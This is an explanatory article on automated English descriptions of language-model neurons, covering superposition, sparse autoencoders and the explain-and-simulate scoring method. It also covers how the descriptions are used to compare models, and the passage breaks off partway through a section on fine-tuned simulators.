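# Automated descriptions of neurons in language models and their use for comparing models

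## What neuron descriptions are and why models are compared with them

A neuron description is a short English phrase for what one small unit of a neural network responds to, such as "text about medicine" or "the word after a comma". Researchers first wrote these phrases by hand. Since 2023 they have also used language models to write them, which makes it possible to describe every neuron in a model instead of a small sample. Once two models each have a full set of descriptions, researchers can look for neurons whose descriptions agree. Whether those neurons are counterparts depends on how "counterpart" is defined and how accurate the descriptions are.

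### Neurons and their activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token, predicts the next one. Most current language models are transformers, networks that hold a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and update it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, also called the MLP. The attention part carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately. The neurons that people describe are the hidden units of the feed-forward part.

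A single neuron does very little. It multiplies the incoming vector x by its own input weights w, adds a constant b, and puts the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ:

a = σ(w · x + b)

The number a is the neuron's activation at that token. The neuron also has a vector of output weights, v, and adds a times v to the layer's output. The layer's output is the sum of these contributions from all its neurons, plus a constant. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that a neuron's input weights determine which inputs activate it, and its output weights determine what effect it has later in the model.

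For the sentence "I love dogs", a neuron has three activations, one for "I", one for "I love" and one for "I love dogs" (an example from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, by Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). The activation at "dogs" depends on everything up to that word, because attention has already mixed in the earlier words. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. Because activation is so common, people who describe neurons usually look at the texts where it is strongest. The 16-layer model had 65,536 neurons in all, compared with 98,304 in GPT2-medium and 307,200 in GPT-2 XL.

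### Polysemantic neurons and SAE features

A short phrase like "text about medicine" can accurately describe a neuron only if the neuron responds to one kind of thing. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

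The leading explanation is superposition, meaning that a network represents more features of its input than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with one another, but rare features seldom occur together, so the interference causes little error. If a layer reacts to far more features than it has neurons, its neurons must respond to more than one feature each on average. In real language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found several neurons that are all active on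 the phrase "social security" and otherwise have nothing in common. Together they mark the phrase, but each is also activated by many other inputs, some perhaps more strongly, so an accurate description of any one of them might not mention social security.

A neuron may respond to several situations because the model lacks room, but also because doing so can improve predictions. Bricken and colleagues calculate the loss for a model with one on/off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron is active in only one situation, the model predicts perfectly there and splits its probability equally among three tokens everywhere else, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is active in two situations, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours this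 second arrangement.

This is why much recent work describes a different unit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a layer's activations from a longer list of numbers, most of them zero at any given token. Written out, the layer's activation vector x is approximately

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction in the space of neuron activations, each f is the amount of that direction present at this token, and b is a constant. Each direction is an SAE feature and f is its activation. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they examined most closely.

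An SAE feature has one number per token, just as a neuron does, so anyone with a method for describing neurons can apply it to features unchanged. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) list many studies that did so in their survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. But a neuron is part of the subject model, the model under study, while a feature also depends on the autoencoder trained on that model. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. A good result for features is no evidence that the same method works on neurons. Researchers also still study neurons, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) claims in its title that feed-forward units are almost as interpretable as SAE features.

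### Why neuron 500 has no partner

Even if two models have the same architecture and training data, neuron 500 in the tenth layer of one has no particular relation to neuron 500 in the tenth layer of the other. Training starts from random weights, and nothing in the process assigns a particular role to a particular position. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) explains that this is because swapping two hidden units in a layer, and reordering the weights going in and out to match, leaves the network computing exactly the same function. The paper counts about 10^3498 such reorderings for a network with three layers of 512 units, and only the random seed determines which of them a training run arrives at.

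Reordering one model's neurons to match another's does not fully solve this. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and reached accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of one another. Some units had a nearly perfect counterpart in another network, but others had none. They suggest that one network might use six units to represent human faces where another uses five, leaving one unit without a counterpart. In language models, Gurnee and colleagues correlated neuron activations across GPT2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons had a consistent counterpart.

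Comparing models from different developers is harder. They also differ in width and depth, so the second model may have no layer 30, or no neuron 5,000 in any layer. Their tokenizers also split text differently. One may treat "dogs" as a single token where another produces "dog" and "s", so the two lists of activations have different lengths. Researchers can work around this, for example by averaging over words, but the choice of workaround affects the result.

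English descriptions seem to offer a way to compare neurons across models. A phrase such as "text about medicine" does not depend on the order of the neurons, the width of the layer or the tokenizer. Researchers can therefore describe each model separately and compare the phrases afterwards, without running both models on the same documents. The drawback is that a single phrase has to represent the neuron's behaviour on every possible text.

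### Three meanings of "the same neuron"

Saying that two neurons in different models are the same may mean that they are active on the same text, which one can test by running both models on the same documents. It may also mean that they have the same effect on the output, raising or lowering the chances of the same next tokens. Testing this requires inspecting the output weights or intervening on the neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that ablating neurons with highly correlated activations across models significantly raised the model's loss. This shows that the neurons mattered, but showing that their effects match would need a further test. The weakest claim is that the two neurons received similar labels, which one can check by comparing the labels, without running either model.

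Inputs and effects can easily come apart. Gurnee and colleagues describe late-layer neurons that raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens and others that suppress such a set, including one that makes year numbers between 1700 and 2050 less likely. Imagine two neurons in different models that are both active wherever a year might come next, one promoting years and the other suppressing them. They match on inputs and do opposite things. Geva and colleagues measured how often the next token in a neuron's strongest example was also the token that its output weights favoured most. In layers 1 to 10 this was close to never, and higher up it rose to 3.5%. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real, but for most neurons the text that activates them does not reveal the token they promote. (The figure for the lower layers may understate the link, since Geva and colleagues translated output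 weights into tokens by a method that may only suit the upper ones.)

Two neurons can receive the same label even though they respond to different things. For example, a neuron active throughout medical abstracts and one active only on drug names could both be labeled "medical text". The problem is worse for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several patterns, because two of them may have only one pattern in common and a one-phrase label may describe only that pattern. Neurons that respond to the same thing can also receive different labels. An automatic method labeled one unit in an image classifier "crosswalk", while a human annotator had labeled it "horizontal lines". If two identical units in different networks had received those labels, a comparison of labels would probably have missed the match.

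Similarity between whole models does not show whether their individual neurons do the same thing. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish between networks that contain the same information, such as a token's position in the text, and networks whose individual components do the same specialised computation. Two models could both encode position without either having a neuron dedicated to it.

### Descriptions before language-model explainers

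The simplest way to describe a neuron is to have a person look at what activates it. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in their model, about a quarter of one percent. They collected the 25 text beginnings that activated each one most and asked graduate students in language processing to name any pattern that occurred in at least three. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. The patterns ranged from "ends with 'substitutes'" in the first layer to "TV shows" in the last.

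Vision researchers had by then automated the labelling, but only with a fixed vocabulary. For *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for over a thousand concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They then compared these regions with the regions labelled with each concept, dividing the area of overlap by the total area that either covered. They labelled the unit with the concept that had the highest ratio, provided the ratio was above 0.04. A unit that responds to something missing from the list therefore scores badly. The threshold is low, though they report that the ranking of networks stayed stable under other thresholds. In the highest convolutional layer, human raters accepted 71% of the labels for interpretable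 units, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the lowest layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden had too few words for simple colours and textures.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are worth labelling. They randomly rotated a layer of 256 units, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones, and adjusted the rest of the network to undo the rotation. The network classified images exactly as before, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so at least in that network, the original units were more worth labelling than random mixtures of them.

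*Network Dissection* was already a tool for comparing models. Its scores were meant to be comparable across networks, and Bau and colleagues used them to rank architectures by how many distinct concepts their units detected, with ResNet first and AlexNet last. Networks retrained from new random weights had similar totals. But similar totals don't show that the individual units match. Two networks may have equally many lamp detectors, with no detector in one active on the same lamps as any detector in the other.

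Free-text descriptions arrived with MILAN, the method of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). It represents a neuron by its exemplars, here the 15 images that activate it most strongly, with the active regions marked. Three people each described the exemplars of some 20,000 units from seven vision networks, and the researchers trained a captioning model on the resulting 60,000 descriptions. For a new neuron with exemplars E, MILAN searches for the description d that maximises

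log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The first term rewards a description that a person would probably give for these images. The second penalises one that a person might give for any neuron, with the weight λ set at 0.2. On networks held out of training, MILAN's descriptions were closer to the human ones than the labels from *Network Dissection*. But they could also be badly wrong. MILAN called a unit for brass instruments "noodle dishes", and for a polysemantic unit active on dog faces and cupcakes it left out the cupcakes. The paper calls the descriptions partial and potentially noisy, and *CoSy* (2024), a later work on evaluating such explanations, points out that MILAN's dependence on its own hand-labelled dataset limits it on other tasks.

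MILAN was also used in an early comparison of image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs with classifiers trained on the same photographs with faces blurred. Researchers searched the neuron descriptions for words such as "face" or "nose", inspected the units this found by hand, and counted 213 face-selective units in the ordinary models and 142 in those trained on blurred faces. The descriptions worked well as a search index, and the comparison did not require matching individual face units across models.

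### The explainer, the simulator and the scorer

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL using GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, instead of the trained captioner. Feldhus and Kopf consider this the seminal work for language models, and most later methods also use one model to label the neurons of another.

Gurnee and colleagues found a kind of neuron in GPT2 that is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. To describe such a neuron, a researcher runs GPT2, the subject model, over a large body of text and keeps the excerpts with the strongest activations. The researcher might keep "On Tuesday, the council met" and "In the end, she agreed", with the peak activation marked at "the" and "she". A second language model, the explainer, reads these exemplars and writes a description, such as "words that directly follow a comma".

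The researcher then tests the description on text that the explainer has not seen. One way is to use a simulator, a model that receives only the description and a new sentence and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. Given "After lunch, Maria slept", it should predict a high value at "Maria" and low values elsewhere. The researcher can compare these predictions with the neuron's true activations. A simulator is one kind of scorer, which is any model that judges a description against examples. Another kind reads the description and an excerpt and predicts only whether the neuron is active in that excerpt.

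The choice of test text matters even in this simple case. If the explainer had written "the first word of a main clause", the simulator would have made the same correct prediction for the example about Maria's lunch. Only a sentence like "She bought apples, pears and plums" would reveal the mistake, because the neuron is active at "pears", where no clause begins.

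## The explain-and-simulate procedure

In May 2023, OpenAI released a description and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. GPT-4 served as both the explainer, which wrote each description, and the simulator, which used the description to predict the neuron's activations. The score is the correlation between the simulated and the true activations.

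### Writing the description

The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) report that the OpenAI team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 excerpts and gave the explainer the 20 that activated the neuron most. Giving the explainer random excerpts worked less well.

The explainer receives each exemplar as a list of tokens, each followed by a whole number from 0 to 10. The neuron's highest activation in the exemplars becomes 10, and its other positive activations are scaled in proportion. For a neuron that activates on the token right after a comma, the sentence "On Tuesday, the council met" would have a 10 after "the" and a 0 after every other token. If fewer than a fifth of the numbers are above zero, the prompt can list the non-zero tokens a second time to make them easier to identify.

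In the prompt, the exemplars come after instructions and a few worked examples in which other neurons already have descriptions. The instructions state that each neuron looks for some particular thing in a short document. They require a single-sentence description and forbid lists of example words. GPT-4 then completes the phrase "this neuron activates for", usually with a limit of 60 tokens.

This format suits a neuron with one meaning. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to four kinds of text, including Korean and academic citations. An explainer that follows the instructions has to pick one of the four or find a phrase broad enough to cover them all. If the 20 strongest excerpts all happen to be Korean, the explainer gets no evidence that the neuron responds to anything else.

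Feldhus and Kopf object that the 0–10 scale loses precision. For example, if a neuron's highest activation is 40, an activation of 1 is rounded to 0, so the explainer can't distinguish a token that activates the neuron weakly from one that doesn't activate it at all.

### Predicting activations from the description

The simulator does the explainer's task in reverse, predicting the neuron's activations from the description. Its prompt also contains worked examples and a warning that most activations will be 0.

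The simplest approach would be to have GPT-4 write down a number for each token. The OpenAI team used GPT-4's probabilities instead. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so at the place where a number should go, it assigns some probability to "0", some to "1", and so on up to "10". The simulated activation is the average of the eleven numbers, weighted by these probabilities:

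s = (0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + … + 10·p₁₀) / (p₀ + p₁ + … + p₁₀)

The division is needed because GPT-4 also gives some probability to tokens that aren't numbers. Suppose it gives 5% to "0", 15% to "7", 20% to "8", 10% to "9" and the remaining 50% to other tokens. Dividing by 0.5, the total probability of the numbers, doubles their weights to 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%, so the simulated activation is 0 + 2.1 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 7.1.

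A weighted average can fall between whole numbers, which recovers some of the precision lost to rounding. It also hides some of the simulator's uncertainty. If GPT-4 assigns equal probability to 0 and 10, the result is 5, the same as if it had assigned all the probability to 5.

Doing this separately for each token would require one prompt per token. Instead, the team replaced every number with the word "unknown" and submitted the whole excerpt in a single prompt. In the worked examples, the real numbers start partway through the text, so a number is a plausible next token at any point. The researchers can then check the probability GPT-4 gave each possible number at each "unknown". Because the earlier numbers are hidden too, a wrong guess at one token doesn't affect the next.

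This trick requires the model's probabilities for text in the prompt, which OpenAI's public interface later stopped providing. A newer version has the simulator copy out the text and write a whole number next to each token. If the copy contains a mistake, the program sets every prediction for that excerpt to 0, so even a good description loses its score there.

### The simulation score

To compare the simulated activations s with the true activations a, Bills and colleagues used the Pearson correlation:

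r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here i runs over the tokens, and ā and s̄ are the average true and simulated activations. The numerator grows when the true and simulated activations are above their averages at the same tokens and below them at the same tokens. The denominator keeps r between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true ones, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

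A hypothetical neuron that responds to the names of drugs and diseases would respond to "penicillin" and "pneumonia" in the sentence "They gave penicillin for her pneumonia". It could be described precisely, as "names of drugs and diseases", or vaguely, as "text about health care".

| | They | gave | penicillin | for | her | pneumonia | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 | |
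| Simulated, precise description | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.97 |
| Simulated, vague description | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0.50 |

The true activations average 3.33 and the precise simulation averages 2.67. To get the numerator of the correlation r, we multiply the two deviations from these averages at each token and add up the products, which gives 84.7. The denominator is √(101.3 × 75.3) = 87.4, so r = 0.97. For the vague simulation, the numerator is 10 and the denominator is √(101.3 × 4) = 20.1, so r = 0.50.

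Adding a constant to every simulated value, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves r unchanged. This is why the vague simulation can score 0.50 even though it barely distinguishes "pneumonia" from "gave". If we subtract 4 from each of its values and multiply the results by 5, we get (0, 5, 10, 0, 10, 5). These values are much further apart, but the score is still 0.50. Likewise, if we divide the precise simulation by ten, it never predicts an activation above 0.9, but r is still 0.97.

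It makes sense to ignore scale here because a description like "names of drugs and diseases" doesn't indicate whether the neuron's peak activation is 3 or 300, and the simulator's 0–10 scale is arbitrary. A measure based on absolute errors would score the precise simulation and its shrunken copy very differently. If we divide the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the true activations and subtract the result from 1, the precise simulation gets 0.70 and the copy gets 0.07.

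The correlation is much more sensitive to missing a peak. If the description had been "names of drugs", and the simulator had predicted 0 at "pneumonia" but otherwise the same values as the precise simulation, r would fall from 0.97 to 0.46, slightly below the score of the vague description. So an explainer that accurately describes half of what a neuron does can score lower than one that names only the general topic.

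The Pearson correlation is still one of the better measures available. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) put 18 measures through two sanity checks, which test whether a measure's score changes when some correct labels are missing and when incorrect ones are added. Only five passed both, including the Pearson correlation.

When there are several excerpts, the score is a single correlation over all their tokens, which generally differs from the average of the correlations for each excerpt. The choice of excerpts can therefore change the score considerably.

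### Random text and strongest text

Strong activations are rare, which makes it hard to test a description on random text, even though random text shows how the neuron usually behaves and so seems the fairest option. A neuron that is strongly active at one token in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of being strongly active anywhere in a random sample of 1,000 tokens. When the sample contains no strong activations, the correlation depends on small fluctuations around zero. If the neuron's activation is exactly zero throughout, the formula divides by zero and the score is undefined.

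Bills and colleagues also scored descriptions on top-and-random sets, which combine some of the excerpts that most strongly activate the neuron with randomly drawn ones. The top excerpts ensure that the set contains activity to predict. The random ones penalise descriptions that are too broad. For example, if the description is "English text", the simulator will predict activity in random excerpts where the neuron is inactive.

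Atkinson and Feucht give polysemanticity as another reason. A neuron with several meanings may have no simple description that works on random text. Its strongest excerpts are more likely to share a meaning, so the top-and-random score roughly indicates how well the method would do if polysemanticity were solved. The focus on the strongest excerpts also makes the score more optimistic, because the neuron's behavior at moderate activations counts for little.

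A simulation can also get a positive top-and-random score by identifying the right excerpt but not the right token. Suppose the scoring text consists of one strong excerpt, with activations (0, 0, 10, 0), and one random excerpt, with activations (0, 0, 0, 0). A description that only names the topic might lead the simulator to predict 5 throughout the first excerpt and 0 throughout the second. That gives r = 0.38, although the simulation doesn't distinguish the token that activated the neuron from the others in its excerpt. On the strong excerpt alone, the same simulation has no correlation with the activations because it is constant.

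Whichever set the researchers use, the score only applies to text of the kind they sampled. OpenAI warns that even a high-scoring description may do very poorly on unusual text, because it describes a correlation and leaves out the mechanism behind the correlation. High scores for two models are therefore comparable only if both come from the same kind of scoring set.

### Putting the simulated activations back into the model

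The correlation treats all tokens alike, whether or not the neuron's activation there affects GPT-2 XL's predictions. Bills and colleagues also developed an ablation score, which takes this effect into account. They ran GPT-2 XL again, but replaced the neuron's activation at each token with the simulated one. If the description is good, GPT-2 XL should predict nearly the same next tokens as before.

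To measure "nearly the same", the ablation score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. It also needs a point of comparison, because many neurons matter so little that one could replace their activations with almost anything. For this, the team replaced the neuron's activation with its average over all tokens, μ, which is the best one could do without knowing anything about the text. The score is

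1 − E[ AvgJSD( m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x) ) ] / E[ AvgJSD( m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x) ) ]

where m(x) stands for GPT-2 XL's normal next-token probabilities on text x, and m(x, n = …) for its probabilities after the replacement. AvgJSD is the divergence averaged over the tokens of a text, and E is the average over texts. If the simulated activations change the output by 0.002 on average and the constant μ changes it by 0.010, the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A score of 0 means that the simulation is no better than the constant, and a negative score means that it is worse.

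Unlike the correlation, the ablation score depends on scale. A simulation that gets every peak right but is ten times too small would leave the neuron nearly switched off, which would change the model's output. Researchers therefore have to convert the simulator's 0–10 values to the neuron's own scale before using them in the model, and a bad conversion would lower the score of a good description.

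Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the method's gold standard but note that it takes a lot of compute. The team mostly relied on the correlation score, after finding it to be a reasonable proxy. This gives some reassurance about correlation scores in general, but the two scores may still disagree for a particular neuron. They could easily disagree for a neuron with little influence on the output, because its ablation score would be a ratio of two very small numbers.

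The ablation score tests whether the predicted activations are accurate enough to replace the real ones, so even a perfect score would not show the neuron's function. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might increment a count of sentences. "Periods" would be an equally good description in both cases, and a simulator could reproduce the activations perfectly and so leave the model's output unchanged.

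### What GPT-4 achieved on GPT-2 XL

Most of the scores were low. OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent of the total, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. According to GPT-4's simulations, these descriptions account for most of what the neurons do when they are most active, but not necessarily for most of what they do overall. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later re-tested the best descriptions and found high error rates.

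OpenAI also found that most of the well-described neurons were uninteresting, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many neurons that looked interesting. Anyone who compares two models using only high-scoring neurons may therefore be comparing the models' simplest neurons.

Scores fell from the earlier to the later layers of GPT-2 XL, and they also fell steeply when the team applied the method to larger subject models. OpenAI suggests that the method works worse on larger models "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". This drop makes it harder to compare models of different sizes. For example, if researchers keep only neurons with a score above 0.5, they will probably keep a smaller share of the larger model's neurons, and the neurons they discard will look as if they have no counterpart in the smaller model.

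Using a stronger explainer improved the descriptions, but Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. The team also hired contractors, who wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Larger simulators did better than smaller ones, but not as well as people. These results date from 2023, and researchers have since trained models specifically for explaining and simulating.

Because GPT-4 is both explainer and simulator, it might write descriptions that it can use to predict activations but that mean something different, or nothing, to a human reader. The team checked for this by asking people which descriptions they preferred, and people tended to prefer the ones with higher scores.

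The team also checked whether the descriptions predicted activations better than a much simpler method, a lookup table listing each neuron's average activation on each token. To predict a neuron's activation at "penicillin", one looks up "penicillin" and ignores the rest of the sentence. They also had GPT-4 write descriptions from the tokens with the highest averages, without showing it any text.

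A lookup table would work well for a neuron that responds to drug names but badly for the neuron that is active after commas, because the table has only one number for "the", whether or not the word follows a comma. Comparing a description with the table therefore gives a hint about whether the neuron uses context. One member of the team found many of the less trivial neurons this way, including some that respond to similes.

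### Three ways to raise the score

The descriptions were often too broad, as expected when the explainer is shown only text on which the neuron is active. The team therefore had GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples to its own description, ran them through GPT-2 XL to record the neuron's activations, and had GPT-4 revise the description using the results. For the comma neuron, the sentence about apples, pears and plums would be a useful counterexample. OpenAI reports that revising descriptions this way raised scores.

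Besides revising descriptions, the team tried changing the neurons by training subject models with different activation functions (the σ in a neuron's formula). One was a sparse function, intended to keep most neurons inactive most of the time. Some of these models had neurons with higher-scoring descriptions, which suggests that low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves. However, training a model with a different activation function does not help describe a model that already exists.

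The largest improvement came from giving up on individual neurons. Instead of one neuron's activation, the team described a weighted sum of the activations in a layer,

u = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + θ₃a₃ + …

where the weights θ define a direction in the space of the layer's activations. They began with random weights. GPT-4 wrote a description of u from the excerpts where it was highest, then simulated u from the description. Next, the team held the simulated values fixed and adjusted the weights to increase their correlation with u. With the new weights, u was highest on somewhat different excerpts, so GPT-4 wrote a new description, and the process started again. In effect, the description and the thing it describes move towards each other.

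In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for the layer's neurons, and note that 0.718 exceeds the scores of roughly 98.5% of neurons. So GPT-4 could explain and simulate well when it had a suitable target.

The comparison between directions and neurons is not quite even, because the team selected the directions for their high scores but did not select the neurons that way. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, and many weighted sums of their activations may well track what a simple English phrase describes. GPT-2 XL can contain the information needed to track the phrase without using that particular sum for anything. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, learns its features without reference to any description.

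### Why a description might score poorly

Suppose that a neuron has a score of 0.2. There are at least four possible reasons.

A neuron may be polysemantic, so a description of one of its meanings misses the activation peaks that belong to the others. This problem comes from requiring a single description per neuron, so a better explainer would not solve it. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead splits a neuron's behaviour into components and looks for a separate explanation of each, scored by how well it predicts the neuron's activations on held-out data.

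Alternatively, the neuron may have a single, simple meaning that the explainer failed to identify. For example, the explainer might have described the neuron as responding to medical text because all the exemplars were about medicine, even though the activation always peaked at the name of a drug.

A score can also be low because the simulator is wrong, even if the description is right. If the simulator in the penicillin example had the correct pattern but placed every activation one token too early, r would be −0.46. OpenAI's code can also lower the score, because a line break sometimes merges with the token next to it when GPT-4 processes the text, and the program then enters a 0 for that token regardless of the description. Feldhus and Kopf suggest that a high score, in turn, may reflect the simulator's skill at recognising patterns more than the quality of the description.

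Finally, some neurons may have no short description. OpenAI points out that a neuron might represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for, or behave in a way that is too complex to summarise. A lookup table could completely predict a neuron that responds to 300 unrelated tokens, but no sentence of reasonable length could fully describe its behaviour.

These failures can produce nearly identical scores. In the penicillin example, the accurate description of half the neuron's behaviour scored 0.46 and the vague description of all of it scored 0.50. The first needs an addition and the second needs to be more specific, but a reader cannot tell this from the scores.

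Changing one part of the procedure at a time can help to identify why a score is low. If a person writes a new description and the score rises with the same simulator, the old description was at fault. If a person predicts the activations from the old description better than GPT-4 does, the simulator was at fault. If neither change helps but a lookup table predicts the neuron well, the neuron's behaviour is regular but may be hard to put into a sentence. The OpenAI team made several of these substitutions. People did better than GPT-4 at both writing descriptions and predicting activations, and better-suited units scored higher, so at least three of the four causes probably contributed to the low averages.

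That conclusion is about averages, though, and repeating the substitutions for 307,200 neurons would take an enormous amount of human work. Most individual neurons have only a description and its score. If a neuron in one model scores 0.2 because it is polysemantic, and its true counterpart in another model scores 0.2 because GPT-4 overlooked the pattern, discarding low scores will remove both neurons, and keeping them will mean comparing two descriptions that are wrong in different ways.

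## Better descriptions from the text that activates a neuron

In OpenAI's experiments, people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, so GPT-4 must have missed some patterns. Several later systems look for such patterns in the same kind of evidence, the excerpts on which a neuron is most active. Some present the excerpts to the explainer in a different form, or ask for many descriptions and keep the best one. Others allow more than one description per neuron.

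### Plain text instead of a list of numbers

In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) point out that OpenAI's lists of tokens and activations take four times as many tokens as the text and are hard for a person to follow. They tried four other formats on neurons of GPT-2 XL. Summary gives the excerpt as ordinary text, followed by a list of the tokens in the top tenth of activations. Highlight puts square brackets around those tokens instead, so an excerpt for the neuron that is active after commas would read "On Tuesday, [the] council met". The other two formats combine brackets with a list, and one includes the activation values.

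The Summary format cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, it raised the average simulation score of randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the scores were 0.121 and 0.124, too close to tell apart. Five of the researchers rated descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which format produced them. The average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 for GPT-3.5 and was 4.4 with either format for GPT-4.

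The new format therefore mostly made up for a weak explainer. With a strong explainer, the benefit is a shorter prompt, which leaves room for more exemplars. More exemplars could be useful because OpenAI's prompt had only five per neuron, according to Lee and colleagues (Atkinson and Feucht say it had 20).

### Many candidates for each neuron

In October 2024, the research organisation Transluce released descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) kept the outline of OpenAI's procedure but changed most of the steps.

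The first change comes from the subject model. A neuron in Llama computes its activation from two sets of input weights:

a = SiLU(w₁ · x) × (w₂ · x)

SiLU is a smooth function that is near zero for very negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. The second factor can be negative, so the activation can be too. The team therefore collected the excerpts with the most positive and most negative activations separately and described each set. One neuron has strongly positive activations on phrases like "the east coast" and strongly negative ones on text about Portland and Puget Sound. A description based only on the positive excerpts would miss the neuron's response to Portland and Puget Sound.

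The sign is arbitrary, because the layer computes the same function if we reverse the signs of both w₂ and the neuron's output weights. A counterpart of this neuron in another model could be positive on the west coast and negative on the east, so anyone looking for it has to compare both descriptions.

Choi and colleagues drew text from a million chatbot conversations and a large sample of web pages. They divided it into three equal parts, for finding exemplars, choosing between descriptions (the validation set) and final tests (the test set). The explainer, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, received 10 to 20 exemplars with double curly brackets around the most active tokens. It wrote many candidate descriptions for each neuron, each from a different selection of exemplars. They scored every candidate on a top-and-random set of 20 strongly activating excerpts and five random ones, and kept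 the one with the highest score.

Neuron 8883 in layer 31 shows why this helps. Its exemplars include the English "NOTABUG", the Italian "stabilito" and the Russian "наборов". The explainer wrote these five candidates, shortened here:

| Candidate description | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Terms related to technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| Delimited terms, particularly technical words | 0.04 |
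| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "НАБ" | 0.86 |

The five candidates average 0.25, so a researcher who asked only once would probably have got a useless description. The candidate about stability is based on the words' meaning, but the neuron responds to their spelling. The one about "delimited terms" seems to describe the brackets the team added to the text.

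More candidates give better results, but the gains shrink quickly. If one candidate in five finds a neuron's pattern, five tries succeed 67% of the time and 25 tries almost always. If only one in 50 finds it, 25 tries succeed 40% of the time. After the first few tries, most of the easy neurons have a good description, and further tries only help with the hard ones. Choi and colleagues found that the average score of the best of k candidates follows a power law, which with a ceiling has the form

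score(k) ≈ S − c · k^(−α)

where S is the ceiling and c and α are fitted constants. The curve they fitted to values of k up to 25 correctly predicted the scores for k up to 50.

Adding more worked examples to the prompt lowered the scores, as did asking the explainer to reason before answering. The team suspects that both changes made the candidates more alike, but this can't explain why extra examples hurt even when the explainer wrote only one candidate. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that more worked examples improved descriptions of SAE features. It also found that numerical activations worked slightly better than delimiters for both neurons and SAE features, whereas Choi and colleagues had found numbers worse for neurons. *FADE* does not use a simulator to grade descriptions, so the best prompt may depend partly on the grading method.

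### Training the simulator and the explainer

Scoring 25 candidates for every neuron with a large prompted model would have taken too much compute, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to read a description and an excerpt and directly predict a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token.

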